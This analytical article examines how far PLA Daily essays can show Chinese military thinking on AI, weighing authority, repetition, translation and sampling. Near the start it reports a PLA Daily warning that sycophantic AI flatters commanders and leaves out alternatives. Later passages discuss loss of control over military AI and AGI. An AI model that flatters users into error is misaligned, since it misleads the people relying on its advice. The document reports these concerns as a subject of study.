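# Reading PLA Daily as evidence of Chinese military thinking about AI

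## PLA Daily and what it prints about artificial intelligence

PLA Daily (解放军报, *Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The paper first appeared on 1 January 1956 and now comes out seven days a week. It carries military news, political commentary and essays on the theory of war, and a growing number of its articles concern artificial intelligence (AI). Because the PLA keeps its plans secret, researchers and journalists abroad often use these articles as evidence of what the Chinese military thinks about AI, but they disagree about how much the articles can prove.

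On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily ran an article on AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. According to the article, a model that flatters a commander confirms the choice already made and leaves out alternatives, which makes miscalculation more likely. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) summarized the article the next day in the South China Morning Post of Hong Kong. By 13 June, the Spanish news site Qué! had covered it in *El verdadero peligro de la IA según el ejército chino* (2026), "The real danger of AI according to the Chinese army".

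Within four days, a headline had presented one newspaper article as the army's opinion. In the body of the report, Liu is more careful and attributes the warning to "an article in PLA Daily", but doesn't name its author. Readers can't tell from this whether one officer was arguing a case or the Commission was announcing a position. The headline may still be right, but judging that requires knowing who runs the paper, what sorts of articles it prints and what its essays on AI look like.

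### Owner, staff and readers

The military owns, supervises and staffs PLA Daily, according to *People's Liberation Army Daily*, a profile by State Media Monitor, which classifies state-run media around the world. Since February 2018 the paper has belonged to the PLA News Communication Centre, which the military formed by merging its main news organisations. The Central Military Commission's Political Work Department, which handles Party, ideological and personnel work in the forces, supervises the Centre. The Centre's staff are serving soldiers and civilian employees of the military, and their promotions go through the military's own personnel system. No outside board or regulator can overrule the Centre or the Department. In December 2025, for the paper's seventieth anniversary, Xi Jinping sent the staff a letter telling them to remember that the paper belongs to the Party and serves the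 military, and to keep to the correct political direction.

Lim (2026) writes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization, so the newspaper can't show what individual officers privately believe.

Its main readers are soldiers. According to State Media Monitor, military rules require subscriptions down to the level of the squad, the smallest unit in the army. Civilians can also buy it, for 0.80 yuan a copy or 20.80 yuan a month. China Military Online, the Centre's website, posts many of the articles at around seven in the morning. The Centre counts 360 million users across 91 digital outlets, but that figure covers all its media and is weak evidence of how many people read the newspaper.

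PLA Daily sometimes lets serving officers disagree in print. Wang Jing and Cui Haohao (2026), who belong to a regiment in Xinjiang, contacted the editors to air their views in the paper's message-board column. Their piece about internet slang in the barracks, *热词进军营，说用有讲究*, took up a worry raised by a soldier in another unit. Their example was a soldier who blurted out a piece of gamer's praise while a screen showed a war hero's death. Below their text, the paper printed the opposing views of two named officers. Wang Kai thought that commanders should learn to understand the slang and not try to stamp it out, while Ji Hui replied that roll call and the hall of honour need stricter manners. Slang is a safe subject, however, and the exchange did not concern AI.

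### News, commentary and essays

PLA Daily publishes four main kinds of article. News reports describe events and units. Editorials give the position of the paper as a whole on major political occasions. Commentator articles also appear in the paper's name. Signed essays are usually by officers or military academics. Analysts rank these by authority, with editorials at the top and signed essays well below.

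AI turns up in ordinary news. He Jialong and Chen Xin (2026), in *莫让"AI帮手"成泄密缺口* ("Don't let the 'AI helper' become a leak"), reported from a unit of the People's Armed Police, the internal security force, in Guangxi. A soldier whose training had plateaued was about to type the standards and scoring rules for a five-kilometre run in full kit into a commercial AI app. His platoon leader stopped him, because an outsider could piece together training intensity from such questions. He told the soldier to keep the app but ask general things, such as how to breathe on a long run. The unit then handed out cards with ten points to consider before using AI and ten to check before typing anything in. The story has an obvious moral, but it also records that soldiers were using AI apps on their own phones and that their superiors were working out rules for it, which the theoretical essays rarely mention.

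Short opinion columns have a different tone again. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Race to be first on the track of intelligentization"), written for the Strong Military Forum column, Zhang Xicheng (2026) compares preparing for AI-driven war to a compulsory exam question, and then to a quiz question that goes to whoever hits the buzzer first. Most of the piece is exhortation, but Zhang also complains that some units with new equipment still plan and command out of old habit, and that advanced systems without shared data or trained people amount to scattered technological ornaments.

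How much of this is there? State Media Monitor takes a figure from the paper's own annual report: in 2025 it published more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles connected with Xi's thinking and the Party's political and military agenda. That is about seven a day. The figure lumps the kinds together and does not separate out AI. Lim supplies a count that does, from a searchable collection of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. AI-related articles rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The whole collection averages about 17,000 articles a year, so by 2025 something like one article in seven touched on AI. Lim found them by keyword, which means that the total takes in news items and passing discussions as well as essays. (The two 2025 figures are close only by coincidence, since they count different things.)

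### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA writers describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization equips forces with engines and armour, in the form of tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) connects those forces through networks and information systems. Intelligentization (智能化) brings AI into all parts of the military. PLA writers expect this to result in intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), which some translators render as "intelligent warfare".

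The stages overlap. *国防支出首提"智能化"* (Guo Yuandan 2026) reported in March 2026 that a military spokesman had for the first time listed intelligentization alongside mechanization and informatization as a priority for defence spending. Zhang Junshe, a military affairs expert, told Guo that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started on intelligentization. He described mechanization as the foundation, informatization as the leading element, and intelligentization as the direction. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, calls intelligentization a top priority of Xi's. In July 2026, Xi told the Politburo that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI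 to develop intelligent military* (Varma 2026).

The older term, "informatized", is still in use. In November 2026 the PLA issued a new edition of its official dictionary of military terms, the first since 2011. Kang Zizhan and Jia Qilong (2026) write in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* that the editors renewed over 80% of the content and added terms such as "unmanned cluster saturation attack". China National Radio's website credits their report to PLA Daily. Yet an expert who worked on the dictionary told Kang and Jia that it meets the basic needs of joint operations under future *informatized* conditions. Someone who had read only the theoretical essays might have expected "intelligentized".

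### The theory essays

Those essays appear often and fairly regularly. In November 2026 the paper's essays on AI and war included:

- PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), on how AI makes operations more effective, which the website of People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, reprinted on 3 November;
- an essay of 12 November on how fighting forces evolve as they adopt AI, the specimen examined below;
- PLA Daily's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026), on using AI to turn military theory into practice, reprinted on 17 November;
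- Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, on how intelligentized warfare changes the way commanders understand a battle, on 24 November;
- China Military Online's *提升智能化条件下战略管理质效*, on strategic management "under intelligentized conditions", on 26 November.

All five dates are Tuesdays or Thursdays, and the June article on sycophancy also ran on a Tuesday. Essays on intelligentized warfare appear in general theory columns. Zhang and Meng wrote for one called Military Forum (军事论坛), and the strategic management piece carries the label "Study the military, study war, study fighting".

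The essay of 12 November is a good example because it is typical in form and fairly rich in content. Its title, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, means roughly "Grasp the features of the operational system's intelligentized evolution". An "operational system" here means all the sensors, commanders, weapons and support that fight together. The byline on China Military Online lists Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng without a rank, unit or column label, so readers can't tell from it whether these writers teach at an academy, command troops or work on the Commission's staff.

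Some essays of this type start with a quotation from the Marxist canon. For example, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), which the People's Daily website reprinted in October, begins by quoting Friedrich Engels on how new technology forces changes in fighting methods, often against the will of commanders. Sheng, Liang and Song instead begin with a short introduction stating that AI has changed the rules of the battlefield, followed by four parts of three points each.

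The opening part covers the causes, which are better technology, competition between the major powers, and the inability of human staff to process all the data that modern sensors collect. The next part describes how the system works once it includes AI, and contains Sheng and colleagues' most substantial proposal. They argue that a command tree in which every order passes down from the centre is too slow, so commanders should concentrate on writing rules of engagement, limits of authority and procedures for cooperation in advance. Many small "micro decision centres" could then sense, judge and act on their own within those rules.

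The third part of the article describes the effects of AI in stages. AI first improves parts of a system without changing its overall structure. Once AI use passes a threshold, the command structure flattens and parts of the force become autonomous. In the last stage, the system learns and adapts by itself, though the article stresses that this involves more than removing people and that more autonomy calls for more supervision.

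The last part covers risk and contains most of the essay's concrete requests. Because nobody, including the developers, can fully see how an AI system reaches its answer, the authors want stability tests before any system enters service, human review of its output at points in the decision chain, and an automatic handover to human judgement when the system's confidence is low. To protect against poisoned data and cyberattack, they recommend a distributed network instead of a linear one, and monitoring that isolates faults quickly. They end with the risks of arms racing and loss of control, and ask for humans to keep final control and for international rules that set red lines for military AI.

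The second part of the essay describes a human role that moves from "in the loop", approving each step, to "on the loop", supervising and intervening, and that may eventually move "out of the loop". The fourth part calls for final human control to be made explicit, but the essay never explains how a person outside the loop would exercise it. Given what the essay says about command, the most likely answer is that people would exercise control through the rules they write before the fighting starts, but this is an inference and the essay doesn't state it. A journalist could accurately quote the essay for either "human out of the loop" or "final control".

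The essay is also oddly general. It never mentions the PLA or names any country, particular weapon, exercise or budget, and it doesn't place any military at any of its three stages. Most of its recommendations start with 要 (*yao*, "must" or "should") and have no grammatical subject, so it is unclear who should carry them out. Zhang and Meng write in much the same way. Each of their main headings has the form "from X to Y": from the individual brain to a combination of human and machine, from piecing together scarce information to filtering a surplus of it, from certain deduction to a contest of probabilities. These are claims about where war is going, and linking them to anything the PLA has decided or built would take further evidence.

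### Why outsiders use it, and three ways to read it

Foreign analysts rely on PLA Daily mostly because it is available. War plans are secret, and State Media Monitor notes that China does not publish detailed spending for individual military units. PLA Daily is public, appears every day and goes back seventy years. The University of Southern California's library offers it as a database and describes it as the PLA's "authoritative" outlet for military news. In China analysis, "authoritative" means that a text speaks for an institution, not that it is accurate. Full-text search also lets researchers count how often an idea appears instead of quoting one essay. Lim counted the articles each year that explicitly leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

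The essays are read in three broad ways. Some readers take them as policy, reasoning that because the Commission owns the paper and its political department supervises every page, an essay shows what the military has decided or is about to decide. Lim holds a cautious version of this view, in which a line that the paper repeats for years shows institutional commitment, whatever officers privately believe. Others see the essays as internal debate, with officers and academics making proposals to one another on matters that their superiors have not settled. Still others read them as propaganda, written for its effect on the ranks or on foreign governments.

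## Whether a signed essay states policy, argues a case or spreads a message

All three readings depend on whom an essay speaks for, and the byline is the first evidence of that. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, rank Chinese official statements by the authority of their source. Their subject is how Beijing warns an adversary before it uses force. Among newspapers they put People's Daily at the top, because it speaks for the Communist Party's Central Committee. They sort its articles as follows, from most to least authoritative:

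- editorial department articles (本报编辑部文章), which the paper kept for the gravest quarrels between communist parties and had stopped printing by 2013;
- editorials (社论);
- commentator articles (本报评论员文章), the lowest class that speaks for the paper and so for the Central Committee;
- "quasi-authoritative" articles, under bylines such as "observer" or "special commentator", which matter more than ordinary comment but don't clearly speak for the paper;
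- everything else, including news reports and signed articles, which do not speak for the regime.

PLA Daily publishes its own editorials and commentator articles. Godwin and Miller treat these as the newspaper's institutional voice, but put their authority "a step or more removed" from that of People's Daily. A signed essay in PLA Daily therefore ranks low because of both its format and the newspaper it appears in.

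In a crisis, an analyst can use the ranking to measure how far China's warnings have escalated. Before China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, its protests came first from regional officials and then from the Foreign Ministry, while People's Daily moved from lesser commentary to editorials. In an editorial of 25 December 1978, the newspaper told Hanoi not to complain later that it had received no clear warning, and China attacked less than eight weeks afterwards. The wording alone is a poor guide, because many of the same threats also appear in minor commentary. In 1999, PLA Daily spoke as an institution in a similar campaign, alongside People's Daily and the top leaders. The campaign came after Taiwan's president described the island's ties with the mainland as a "special state-to-state" relationship. In a commentator article on 18 August, PLA Daily declared that the PLA would rather lose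 a thousand men than give up an inch of territory.

Only part of the method applies to essays on AI. A government issuing a threat wants foreigners to understand it, whereas the theory pages are written for Chinese officers. Godwin and Miller could also check the warnings against whether China then used force, but no comparable event will confirm an essay about "micro decision centres". And because theory essays are normally signed, the ranking puts nearly all of them in its lowest class, whether a general or a lieutenant wrote them.

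The ranking still rules out treating one signed essay as proof that the Chinese military has decided something. The temptation to do so is growing because better sources are disappearing. Morris (2026) points out in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the books outsiders used to learn PLA doctrine from are out of date and few new ones appear. He doesn't think PLA Daily fills the gap, since its articles either lack detail about how the PLA would use new technology in wartime or are full of political jargon.

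### What authorization proves

The argument for reading the essays as policy is that the military controls the paper. If Lim is right that nothing appears in it without institutional authorization, every essay was published deliberately.

Articles in the paper can also foreshadow events. On 11 November 2025 it announced that the army's struggle against corruption had entered a "new critical juncture", in a series that ran to at least 26 articles. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. Someone who had read the series as a statement of policy would have been less surprised than most. But China Brief, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, warned in February 2026 that after the purge it is easy to see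 confirmation in every article. Readers in November could reasonably have thought the phrase referred to the fallout from an earlier case. The series was also part of a disciplinary campaign, which top leaders direct, so it is weak evidence of how they treat a theory column.

An editor who authorizes an essay for PLA Daily has judged it fit to print, but that doesn't mean the military has adopted its position as policy. For example, the paper ran two officers' opposing views on barracks slang, which can't both have been policy. Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, strikes about the right balance in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He calls the contents of PLA Daily "far from authoritative guidance" but says that publication brings the military establishment's "tacit endorsement". On that account, an essay is decent evidence of what an officer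 is allowed to say about AI in public.

### Officers making a case

Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, argues that any military hoping to run fast, closely coordinated operations needs an open professional conversation about equipment and tactics. He concludes that, apart from factual news, most of what PLA writers publish on tactics is "just opinions, not statements of PLA intentions". He advises analysts to check who wrote a text and where the author works. He also passes on a rule of thumb from CNA, an American research organisation, that authoritative books tend to have an editorial committee and to have gone through the relevant departments, while other books have individual authors. Sheng, Liang and Song's essay of November 2026 lists three names and no unit, so it looks much more like the work of individual authors.

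Mattis overstates how much of the conversation is public. Dai Xu, an air force colonel and prolific commentator, told an academy audience in 2009 that he wrote many internal reports, some of them for the highest leaders. He said that thinking had no limits, but that propaganda was subject to discipline. The published debate may therefore leave out the sharpest disagreements.

Dahm reads Chinese military writing on AI as debate. He writes that the PLA "is not a hive mind" and that its debates are "robust and often contrarian". Yet most of his article lists points on which Chinese authors agree. They expect AI to extend the existing strategy of paralysing an enemy's information networks, they expect networks everywhere to shorten the time between seeing and acting, and they "uniformly" believe that China is well behind the United States. The nearest thing to a dispute is over whether intelligentized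 warfare is a highly evolved form of informatized warfare or a separate stage. He also reports that Chinese analysts "are directed to" keep humans in the dominant role, which sounds more like an instruction than an opinion.

His history of the previous stage suggests how argument and instruction fit together. In 2002 the government announced in a white paper that war was developing towards informatization. Military writers then argued vigorously about what that meant, and their argument produced the theory and doctrine of informatized warfare. In 2019 the government said in another white paper that intelligentized warfare was emerging, and a new round of essays followed. If the pattern holds, the leadership settles the direction and the officers argue over the details. This would explain why the essays of November 2026 contain so many proposals for using AI and no discussion of whether the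 PLA should use it. It also means that a proposal in PLA Daily may become doctrine, but an analyst can't tell which ones will while the argument is still going on.

### Hawks, morale and admitted weakness

*Propaganda, Not Policy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2013), by Andrew Chubb, examines the PLA officers who call for war on Chinese television. Foreign media often attribute such remarks to senior military leaders because the speakers are generals and admirals. Chubb found that they had backgrounds in academia, intelligence and propaganda, and that none was near the top of a chain of command. Several held official appointments as "external propaganda experts". Luo Yuan, a retired major general and the most famous of them, said that hawks and doves should perform like singers in a coordinated opera. Chubb concluded that hawkish remarks are neither statements of intent nor clues to a debate over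 foreign policy.

PLA Daily had a part in this too. In 2012, the day after Japan bought three disputed islands, Luo wrote a commentary for the paper which state media quoted for days. The second part of Chubb's study, *Propaganda as Policy?*, also from the Jamestown Foundation, describes the standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal earlier that year. China's Foreign Ministry posted a PLA Daily piece on its website warning that the dispute now touched "national dignity and even social stability", which matched what Chinese diplomats were telling their Philippine counterparts about public pressure. The Philippine ships eventually left, and Chubb thinks the war talk helped, though he accepts that many other factors influenced the decision.

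It is hard to apply this to essays on AI, because Chubb studied media personalities commenting on live disputes, and his evidence is about their careers and audiences. A theory essay on command structures has no adversary to frighten and few civilian readers to stir up. Still, Chubb usefully suggests checking whether the authorities themselves translated a piece and placed it where foreign governments would find it.

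Articles that admit weakness are even harder to explain as boasting, because a newspaper meant only to impress foreigners would leave them out. According to Herczegh's *China's Military Self-Critique*, PLA Daily published a long essay in November 2025 that praised progress under Xi but also found "profound deficiencies" in the PLA's joint operations, in which the army, navy, air force and other branches fight together. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* cites two more essays from the paper's Military Forum column, published in February 2025 and June 2026, as signs that the PLA still recognizes such deficiencies.

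But propaganda can also be aimed at the ranks, and self-criticism is routine in that kind. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025) found many articles in which a unit identifies a problem and then "solves" it. The problems were the same ones the PLA has had for years, and no article explained how a solution had entered the guidance for the whole force. The story about soldiers and AI apps in Guangxi, which ends with a set of cards, follows the same pattern.

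Analysts can still learn from such messages by asking why they seemed necessary. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 24* (2026) takes repeated calls for combat effectiveness and political reliability as a hint that training is falling short. By the same logic, when Zhang Xicheng scolds units for planning and commanding out of old habit, he is probably describing a real problem, even though his purpose is to exhort. But this inference can be wrong, because an army may constantly urge its soldiers to be brave without having a problem with cowardice.

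### What repetition adds

A single essay could state policy, argue a case or spread a message, so a run of essays over several years is better evidence. In *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2015) studied military commentators whom he regards as ultimately serving propaganda. He found that isolated articles often lack authority, but that long-term trends in the same commentators' writing can reflect shifts in official thinking. His example is Wang Hongguang, a retired general who grew more critical of North Korea. He still warns against relying too heavily on such writing, because the commentators have little effect on policy. Research on AI has also moved toward using many articles, and Wang and colleagues drew on more than 100 from 16 journals and newspapers for their RAND study.

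Lim's study is much larger. From his collection of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, he took roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control and searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it used language such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Lim cautions that the totals show how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way, and can't replace a close reading of each article. For example, Sheng and colleagues call for final human control, so their essay would count as an affirmation, although they also foresee people moving out of the loop.

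| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Affirming articles as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

Lim reports the two counts, and the shares can be calculated from them if all the affirming articles are among the AI articles, as his description implies. In that case, most of the 3.4-fold rise in affirming articles comes from PLA Daily publishing more about AI. Had the share stayed at 4.7%, it would have printed about 117 affirming articles in 2025. That accounts for some 72 of the 108 additional articles and leaves 36 for a change in emphasis. Even 36 may overstate the change. Lim says that articles linking AI to command, where such a statement would most naturally appear, roughly tripled over the same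 years, so the affirming share among those articles hardly rose.

Lim's main claim still holds, because it depends more on persistence than on growth. PLA Daily made the point in 2018 and was still making it in 2025, after its coverage of AI had more than doubled. Lim takes this as evidence "not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment", meaning that the military has repeatedly authorized the position and declined to revise it.

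It is less clear whom the commitment binds. Lim argues more broadly that Xi may be turning to AI to make up for commanders he doesn't trust. After the investigations of January 2026, only two of the Commission's seven members remained: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. If Lim is right, Xi, who chairs the Commission, may be preparing to override a principle that its newspaper has repeated for years. Even a repeated line, then, may not reliably predict policy.

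The language of the articles supports the same conclusion. They defend human command in operational terms, such as the battlefield and the burden of responsibility, more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim warns against making too much of the ratio, since an argument for the commander's judgement also protects the standing of professional officers against both politicians and algorithms. Officers using the paper to argue their own case would be expected to write this way.

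Lim applies the same standard to what PLA Daily leaves out. He thinks silence shows only that the institution doesn't permit itself to state a problem, not that the military has missed it. For example, he found about 340 articles connecting AI with the quality or management of data, with the annual count rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. PLA Daily also publishes 50 to 70 articles a year that complain about false reporting. Yet he found no article saying that officers frightened by the purges might send up false reports, which would then corrupt the data that military AI relies on.

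Perhaps nobody has made the connection, or perhaps nobody can print it because it would blame Xi's own campaign. Lim says that open sources can't settle the matter, and he bases his argument only on the more modest possibility, that the point can't be printed. He adds that an army can't address what it can't discuss in the place where it "thinks aloud". That claim goes too far, because the Commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against fabricated training results. The leadership is therefore already tackling false reporting by other means, and internal reports like Dai's could cover the link to AI.

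### An essay on artificial general intelligence

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily published a full-page essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, in the Military Forum column on page 7. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities, and the essay treats it as much more disruptive than the AI that armies use today. Rong and Hu both work at the College of Joint Operations of China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders.

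Rong and Hu organize the essay around four questions: whether AGI will make war disappear, become the ultimate deterrent, change the nature of war or overturn the theory of war. On the first question, they start from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will. AGI should make such mistakes rarer, so there may be fewer wars. They reply that not every war starts from a mistake, and that AGI is opaque and unpredictable. It might also make leaders overconfident, and if it favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence, which makes war more likely.

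The essay reaches no verdict on deterrence. It argues that AGI loses much of its power to deter if humans keep the authority to fire, but that machines will decide who lives and dies if humans hand that authority over. It also leaves open whether people could supervise a system more intelligent than themselves. It is firmer in arguing that war will remain a matter of compelling an enemy to submit and that AI needs to stay under human control. It ends by advising readers to embrace AGI boldly and remain cautious.

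Under Godwin and Miller's ranking, the essay does not speak for the regime, because it is a signed article on an inside page of the less authoritative newspaper. The editors' framing fits this, since they promise in an introductory note to explore the questions with the reader, and Ye Chaoyang recommends an open mind in an afterword.

The essay's English translator gives it more weight because Hu was a major general and chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed the order for one of his military honours. The translator argues that when such a man writes about AGI in PLA Daily, "it is not futurism". This is a fair judgement of Hu's expertise. He knows how the PLA simulates war and teaches people who may one day command it, so his worries deserve more attention than a columnist's. But his career can't show that the Commission shares them. Luo Yuan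 was also a major general, and foreign reporters wrongly took his rank to mean that he spoke officially.

Repetition is a better test of endorsement, and only part of the essay passes it. Its demand for human control matches a line that PLA Daily has printed every year since at least 2018. The translator acknowledges that the essay's warnings about AGI had no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is reasonable to conclude that two well-placed scholars took the loss of control over AGI seriously in January 2025, and that the military's newspaper was willing to publish their warnings.

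## How translation and selection change the picture

Most foreign readers see PLA Daily's essays in English, after an analyst or reporter has chosen the essay and a translator has chosen the words. Either choice can change what the Chinese military seems to think, even if every quotation is accurate.

### What 智能化 becomes in English

The PLA's main word for its AI ambitions, 智能化 (*zhinenghua*), has no natural English equivalent. The suffix 化 works much like "-ization", as in 现代化 (modernization). 智能 means intelligence in the sense of mental ability, and also "smart", as in the Chinese word for smartphone. 智能化 therefore means making something smart. It doesn't contain the word "artificial", and Chinese writers apply it to factories as readily as to armies.

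"Intelligentization" and "intelligentized" convey a process and parallel "mechanization" and "informatization". But they sound strange in English, so readers may imagine an exotic doctrine when the Chinese word is ordinary. The translator of the January 2025 essay on AGI concedes in *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* that "intelligentized" is awkward, but calls it the standard rendering in Western scholarship. Some scholars spell the noun "intelligentisation", and others have tried "smartification" and "AI-ification". China's official translators have used "smart", for example in the English version of a 2015 white paper on military strategy.

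*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a CNA study, translates 智能化战争 as "intelligent warfare". This reads easily but drops the sense of 化 ("-ize"), which indicates a process of change. Readers could take "intelligent warfare" to mean a kind of war that armies already fight, or war fought cleverly, whereas a PLA author who writes about becoming "intelligentized" may well think that the PLA has barely begun.

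In autumn 2019, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top institute for the study of war, wrote a weekly series for PLA Daily on how data could advance 军事智能化. In their footnotes, Pollpeter and Kerrigan translate the phrase as "military intelligentization" for the first article, but as "military intelligence" for the sixth and seventh. The second translation is worse because English speakers will take it to mean spying.

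A translator can't settle what "intelligentized warfare" means by looking up a definition. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the articles they read never define the term. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) thinks that Chinese definitions of intelligentization are deliberately vague. PLA writers also use the word inconsistently.

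The English translation of a term also affects what a researcher finds. Someone who searches an English database for "intelligentized warfare" can miss a study with "intelligent warfare" in its title. Searching in Chinese avoids that problem but has others.

### Did Xi call for it in 2017?

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, writes that Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times at the Communist Party's 20th Congress in October 2022, and that the concept was not mentioned at the 19th Congress in 2017. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, however, begin their sample of articles on 18 October 2017 because, they say, Xi told the 19th Congress that day that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Which account is right determines whether the officers who wrote about intelligentization between 2017 and 2022 were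 following the Party's most important policy speech or writing about the concept before it appeared there.

Readers can settle questions about translation by checking the Chinese text. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, has published the 2017 report in Chinese and English, and the Beijing Municipal Government has done the same for the 2022 report.

| Congress | Chinese phrase | Official English | Subject |
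|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 加快军事智能化发展 | "speed up development of intelligent military" | Armed forces |
| 2022 | 推动制造业高端化、智能化、绿色化发展 | "higher-end, smarter, and greener production" | Manufacturing |
| 2022 | 机械化信息化智能化融合发展 | "mechanization, informatization, and the application of smart technologies" | Armed forces |
| 2022 | 信息化智能化战争 | "informatized and intelligent warfare" | Armed forces |

Xi did call for intelligentization in 2017, so Takagi is wrong on this point. The official English could have misled him, since "intelligent military" doesn't look like the name of a concept. But the official translators didn't write "intelligentization" in 2022 either, so his count of three must come from the Chinese. Hudson Institute's *Can China Build World Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the same count with the Chinese characters beside it. A paper from Japan's Ministry of Defense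 repeats the sentence and cites the Chinese text. Takagi may have compared the Chinese report of 2022 with the English report of 2017, in which case the translation could explain his mistake, or he may have overlooked one phrase in a very long speech.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan have the history right, but their quotation is hard to check. They put their own literal translation in quotation marks but cite the state newspaper China Daily, which used the official phrase, "speed up development of intelligent military", in its report of the speech. A reader who looked there for "intelligentization" could easily conclude that Xi never said it.

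The evidence supports a weaker version of Takagi's claim. In 2017 the phrase was one item in a list of tasks for combat readiness, and Xi's targets for 2020 included mechanization and informatization but not intelligentization. By 2022 he was naming all three together and telling the PLA to study intelligentized warfare. The emphasis clearly grew, though the count of three exaggerates the growth by including a line about factories. The count also omits Xi's 2022 call for faster development of 无人智能作战力量, "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", because the phrase lacks the suffix in the search term 智能化. The omitted phrase is closer to an actual weapons programme than any other in the table.

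### AGI or general-purpose AI

In the phrase 通用人工智能, 人工智能 is the normal term for artificial intelligence, and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". The phrase can therefore mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, a system such as a chatbot that handles many tasks without matching humans at most of them. The translator's choice determines whether a Chinese official who asks for more 通用人工智能 appears to be joining a race to build a humanlike mind or asking for adaptable software.

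Context usually helps. An author who compares the system with human intellect or worries about losing control of it probably means AGI, and one who lists current products probably doesn't. Usage in one field is weak evidence for another, since an economic planner and a military theorist could use the same phrase for different things. Rong and Hu removed the difficulty in their PLA Daily essay of January 2025 by printing the English letters AGI in the Chinese title. Their warnings about machines that outthink their commanders can't be a mistranslation of remarks about chatbots. (A researcher who searched titles only for 通用人工智能, however, would not have found the essay.)

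### Fifty-two articles or a whole year

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for two terms, "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", in articles published up to 1 December 2020. They ended up with 52 articles from six outlets and sorted them by theme. About 36 of the articles (69%) came from PLA Daily.

Comparing Chinese military writers shows the range of their opinions about AI. Most want humans to stay in command, particularly of strategy, while a minority expect machines to replace people completely because combat will become too fast and complex for them. Some think cheap robots will make war more likely because fewer people will die and fighting will cost less money. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of what intelligentized warfare is.

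The sample can't show how common each opinion is. Lim's keyword search found 967 PLA Daily articles on AI in 2018 alone, so about 36 articles from more than three years are a small fraction of the coverage, even allowing for the news items in Lim's total. Some writers also appear more than once. China Youth Daily's 4% share comes to two articles, and the two that Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite from that newspaper are both by Li Dapeng. The three articles they cite from the 2019 series on data also share authors. When Pollpeter and Kerrigan write "most PRC writers", they are describing a majority within this small collection.

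Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, avoided the problem of search terms by reading every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132, or 36%, dealt with intelligentization or the military use of AI. He counted four main themes:

- **Military decision-making (40 articles).** AI would speed up commanders' choices and predict how a plan will turn out. Some authors foresee AI first advising commanders, then drafting whole operational plans, and finally dominating decisions in battle.
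- **Unmanned weapons (27).** Authors discuss swarms that coordinate like bees or birds, and autonomous craft that attack ships from the deep sea.
- **Cognitive domain operations (14).** These aim to change what people think and feel, for example with deepfakes, or with messages targeted in the way that companies target advertisements.
- **Situational awareness (10).** AI would sort the flood of data from satellites, radars and the internet into a picture that a commander can use.

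The four counts add up to 91, so at least 41 of the 132 articles were about something else, such as training or logistics, or mentioned AI only in general terms.

Takagi also read the articles that don't mention AI, so his 36% measures how often AI comes up, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan's design can't do. The figure also suggests that the theory pages are unusual, because by Lim's totals AI appeared in only about one PLA Daily article in seven in 2025, even after years of growth. Someone who reads only the theory essays will therefore overestimate how much attention AI gets in the newspaper as a whole.

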